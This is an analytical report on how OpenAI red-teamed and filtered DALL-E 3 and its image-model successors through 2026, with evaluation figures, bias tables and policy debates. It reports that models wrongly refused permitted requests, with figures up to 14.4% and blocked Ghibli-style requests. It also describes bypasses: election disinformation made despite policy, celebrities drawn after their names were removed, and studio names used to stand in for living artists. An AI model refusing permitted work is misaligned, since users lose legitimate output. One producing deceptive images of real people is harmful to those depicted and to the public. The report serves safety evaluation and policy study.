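The DALL-E 3 system card describes a process that began with open-ended testing, which exposed gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm imagery. The card has no section on self-harm imagery. For selected topics, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand the red teamers' prompts into a larger set. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model in front of DALL-E 3 refused each forbidden request or rewrote it to comply with policy.

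The two accounts are compatible, because prompts that GPT-4 developed from a tester's example would count as synthetic data. If that is what happened, some of OpenAI's internal evaluations came from red teaming, even though OpenAI built and scored them. Neither account shows whether the 500 synthetic prompts about public figures were developed from testers' examples.

Reusing prompts also helps measure how often a problem occurs. As OpenAI had told NIST, red teaming alone cannot do this. The company can turn one tester's successful prompt into hundreds of similar ones and run them again whenever it changes the system. But the evaluations that Ahmad and colleagues describe check only the text that reaches DALL-E 3, so a rewritten prompt could pass and still produce a forbidden picture. The early version, for example, drew celebrities even after ChatGPT had removed their names from the prompt.

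## Did the safeguards hold after release, and which still apply?

In 2024, outside researchers found that ChatGPT could still produce misleading election pictures. OpenAI had named no new safeguard for this risk. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures, though it still refused to imitate living artists. By late 2026 it had withdrawn DALL-E 3 and the GPT-4 models it still listed, so the remaining 2023 safeguards are in the rules and filters of newer systems.

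### Fake election pictures

In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, independently tested the image generators ChatGPT Plus (the paid version of ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3), Microsoft's Image Creator, Midjourney and DreamStudio. For *Fake Image Factories*, researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election, ran each one on all four tools, and judged 41% of the 160 results to be election disinformation. The pictures included President Joe Biden in a hospital bed and election workers smashing voting machines, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024).

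The overall rate is a poor guide to ChatGPT's own rate. Midjourney failed in 26 of its 40 runs (65%), which leaves about 40 failures in the 120 runs on the other three tools. Those three averaged one failure in three runs, but ChatGPT's rate could be higher or lower. Even if it were known to be one in three, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, because ChatGPT had only 40 runs. The BBC's *AI can be easily used to make fake election photos* reports that the researchers were trying to work around the rules, so the test also doesn't show how often ordinary users get such pictures.

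The Center found that ChatGPT Plus, Image Creator and Midjourney all failed to prevent misleading images of voters and ballots, although each had a policy on election disinformation. One prompt that produced a convincing picture asked for boxes of ballots in a dumpster. Many of DALL-E 3's new safeguards looked for a public figure, by name or by face, but this scene doesn't need to include one. Red teamers had found the same weakness before release, so the Center's test shows that it had not been fixed. The test is much weaker evidence about whether the safeguards for public figures worked.

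Later in 2024 the group tested Midjourney and ChatGPT again, this time on political figures. Its summary, *Fake Image Factories II*, reports that Midjourney produced misleading images of Biden and Donald Trump in half of the tests, but gives no rate for ChatGPT. The focus on Midjourney suggests that ChatGPT did better, but it is unclear by how much.

Microsoft offered DALL-E 3 to the public through its Bing tools, including Image Creator, before ChatGPT did. By 19 October 2023, The Verge Today (2023) was reporting that the advertised guardrails hadn't always worked, and that users had made images combining the World Trade Center with the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. Microsoft may have used different filters from those OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, so Image Creator's results should not count for or against ChatGPT's safeguards.

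### Whom DALL-E 3 showed by default

OpenAI published new figures on bias in DALL-E 3 when it released the model's successor, 4o image generation. They appear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), dated 25 March. OpenAI gave both systems prompts that left out gender and race, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and ran each prompt 20 times. For prompts about one person, it found:

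| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men as a share of people shown | 86% | 79% |
| White people as a share of people shown | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

For nearly two-thirds of these prompts, all 20 of DALL-E 3's pictures showed the same gender. This is a poor result for a system that OpenAI had changed before launch to add variety. The skew toward men is also odd, because the people in the 2023 alpha trial's images were mostly female. Different prompts could explain the reversal, since a test with many occupations might produce more images of men, but OpenAI doesn't discuss it.

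OpenAI ran this comparison itself when it introduced the newer model, and it published only a few of the prompts. It concluded that 4o image generation was less biased on all its metrics, but said the pictures still favoured men. The share of people the test classed as East Asian fell from 7% to 2% for prompts about one person, and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups.

### The rules OpenAI changed in March 2025

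OpenAI built 4o image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new system could also transform pictures that users uploaded. OpenAI said it could produce more realistic images and follow detailed instructions, and that without safeguards it could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them.

OpenAI later relaxed its rule on public figures. With DALL-E 3, it had tried to prevent any image of a public figure. The new rule allowed images of adult public figures but blocked particular uses, such as erotic or hateful pictures, as well as photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

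OpenAI also loosened its rules on violence and hate symbols. Users could generally show violence in artistic or fictional settings, and could create hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context as long as the image did not clearly praise an extremist agenda.

OpenAI kept the refusal to imitate living artists, which it called "a conservative approach". The refusal did not cover studios' styles, so users could get much the same picture by naming a studio instead of an artist. Users made large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT sometimes blocked such requests even though OpenAI meant to allow them. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had said its policies prevented images that directly mimic a living artist's work, but PC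 Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* pointed out that Hayao Miyazaki, the director most associated with the Ghibli style, is alive.

OpenAI was stricter about children. At launch, it barred users from editing uploaded photorealistic pictures of them and used a classifier to find such pictures. In OpenAI's test, the classifier recognised 97% of the children but only about 78% of the adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children.

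For a while, both the old and new rules applied. Willison noted that OpenAI was introducing the new system gradually, and that ChatGPT still made images with DALL-E for some users without showing which system it was using.

### The argument over public figures

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the changes in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She argued that employees cannot foresee most good uses of a new tool, so they should not decide in advance what people may create. She added that broad refusals feel safe partly because nobody sees the jokes, lessons and conversations they prevent. In her view, OpenAI should look for a risk of real harm and not refuse a request merely because it makes staff uncomfortable.

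Her best example was a request to make someone in a picture look heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. The model used to refuse, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. On public figures, she wrote that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was important enough for special protection, and preferred to let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves. She also said that better technical controls allowed more precise rules, and denied that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards.

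BGR objected that OpenAI was making it too easy to create deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. The Decoder also suspected commercial and political motives, since OpenAI's rival xAI placed almost no restrictions on images from its Grok 3 chatbot and AI companies were under pressure in the United States to moderate less. Such motives wouldn't refute Jang's argument, because a company can have them and good reasons too.

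Mistaken refusals and mistaken permissions harm different people. If the model refuses to draw a heavier figure, the user loses something and nobody in particular is protected, whereas a deceptive picture of a politician harms the politician and the people who believe it. An opt-out also requires the person depicted to know that the list exists and to act before someone makes the picture. Jang's argument about the hidden harms of refusal supports allowing satire and history lessons, but it doesn't show that consent should be the default.

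OpenAI later made a concession on this point for video. After public figures complained about videos from its Sora 2 generator, it promised stronger protection against copying the voice and likeness of people who had not opted in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* also prohibited users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, and from creating images to impersonate, harass or defraud. The consent rule covers ordinary people, but software can't easily tell whether someone in an uploaded photo has agreed.

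### What red teamers' prompts showed about the new filters

OpenAI recruited external red teamers for 4o image generation from its Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They began after internal tests had shown what the model could do, and they were free to look for ways around its safeguards. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Its addendum thanks the red teamers as a group, whereas the 2023 cards named theirs.

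The resulting test measured how often forbidden images got through and how often the system refused acceptable requests. With only the filters before and after image generation switched on, 4.5% of results broke the rules and the system refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. In the category of violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the system with all safeguards on refused about one in five acceptable requests.

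The chat model's refusals, an extra safeguard, stopped roughly a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. OpenAI had not reported wrongful refusals for GPT-4V.

Some of the results need careful reading. OpenAI reports a 99.9% success rate on red teamers' requests for illicit instructions, from only 25 examples. With one yes-or-no score per example, the rate could be 96% or 100% but nothing in between, so OpenAI must have calculated it another way. On a set of prompts meant to reflect real use, the full system wrongly refused 0.7% of acceptable requests, but 6.8% of results broke the rules. That is a higher rate than in the red teamers' test, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

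### Inferences about people after GPT-4V

OpenAI carried GPT-4V's risk categories over to GPT-4o, which could also listen and speak. More than 100 external red teamers tested versions of the model from March to June 2024 for the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Their tests covered identifying people, ungrounded inferences, sensitive traits and working out where a photo was taken. Testers in the third of four phases had a version that produced images, about nine months before the public got one.

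OpenAI's GPT-4o measurements of identification and inference concern voices, so they can't be compared with GPT-4V's rates for photos. GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98% of cases, up from 83% for an early version. It was also supposed to answer when the words revealed who the speaker was, as with a famous line by Abraham Lincoln, and did so in 83% of cases, up from 70%.

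For sensitive traits, OpenAI moved away from the refusals it had trained into GPT-4V. GPT-4o would cautiously identify a speaker's accent as British, for example, but would refuse to judge the speaker's intelligence. The share of correct responses across both behaviours, which OpenAI scored together, rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI thus kept the idea of an ungrounded inference but distinguished it more clearly from inferences the evidence supports.

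### The position in late 2026

OpenAI no longer offers DALL-E 3. Its *Deprecations* page records that it announced the model's withdrawal from the API on 14 November 2025 and removed it on 12 May 2026. OpenAI has also retired the DALL-E version of ChatGPT, according to its help page, *Images in ChatGPT*.

The original GPT-4V is almost certainly no longer available either. OpenAI scheduled the remaining GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo models in the API to shut down on 23 October 2026, and its November list no longer includes them among the models awaiting shutdown. The remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on that list are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

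OpenAI released its current image model, Images 2.6, to developers on 4 November 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the photo editor Picsart and the AI platforms fal and Higgsfield tested the model in early access. These companies are more like the alpha users of 2023 than red teamers.

For its predecessor, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) on 8 September. OpenAI warns that greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing, and says that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes break its rules. As in 2025, the restriction depends on what the image does to the person rather than on whether the person is famous. The card mentions neither the opt-out for public figures nor the refusal to imitate living artists, so it doesn't show whether those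 rules still apply.

The layers of protection closely resemble those of DALL-E 3. One model checks the request, and another checks any uploaded picture and the finished image. The *System Card: ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Thinking mode* (April 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automatic grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 results broke the rules. The check on images caught most of these, 598, and the check on prompts caught another 60, leaving 27 that neither check caught.

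OpenAI reports in the Images 2.5 card that the more detailed of the two new models let through forbidden images for 1.09% of hostile prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that is not statistically significant. On political prompts the rates were 0.35% and 1.06%, which match one and three failures out of 282.

Neither 2026 card reports any external red teaming of the kind described in 2023 and 2025. Both rely on automated tests with prompts that OpenAI designed. The only possible outside check is a bioweapons expert's review of Images 2.0, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the expert was an employee. The expert found that, in limited cases, the pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks. Red teamers had found minimal risk of this kind in DALL-E 3. OpenAI has since added a biological safety check to its image models and kept it for Images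 2.5, although that model tested below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk.

OpenAI has also added ways to identify generated images since DALL-E 3, for which it had an internal detection tool. Images 2.5 adds a standard record of origin to each file and an invisible watermark using Google DeepMind's SynthID. These can help people check where an image came from, but they don't stop anyone from making a false one, and OpenAI acknowledges that no single method is enough.
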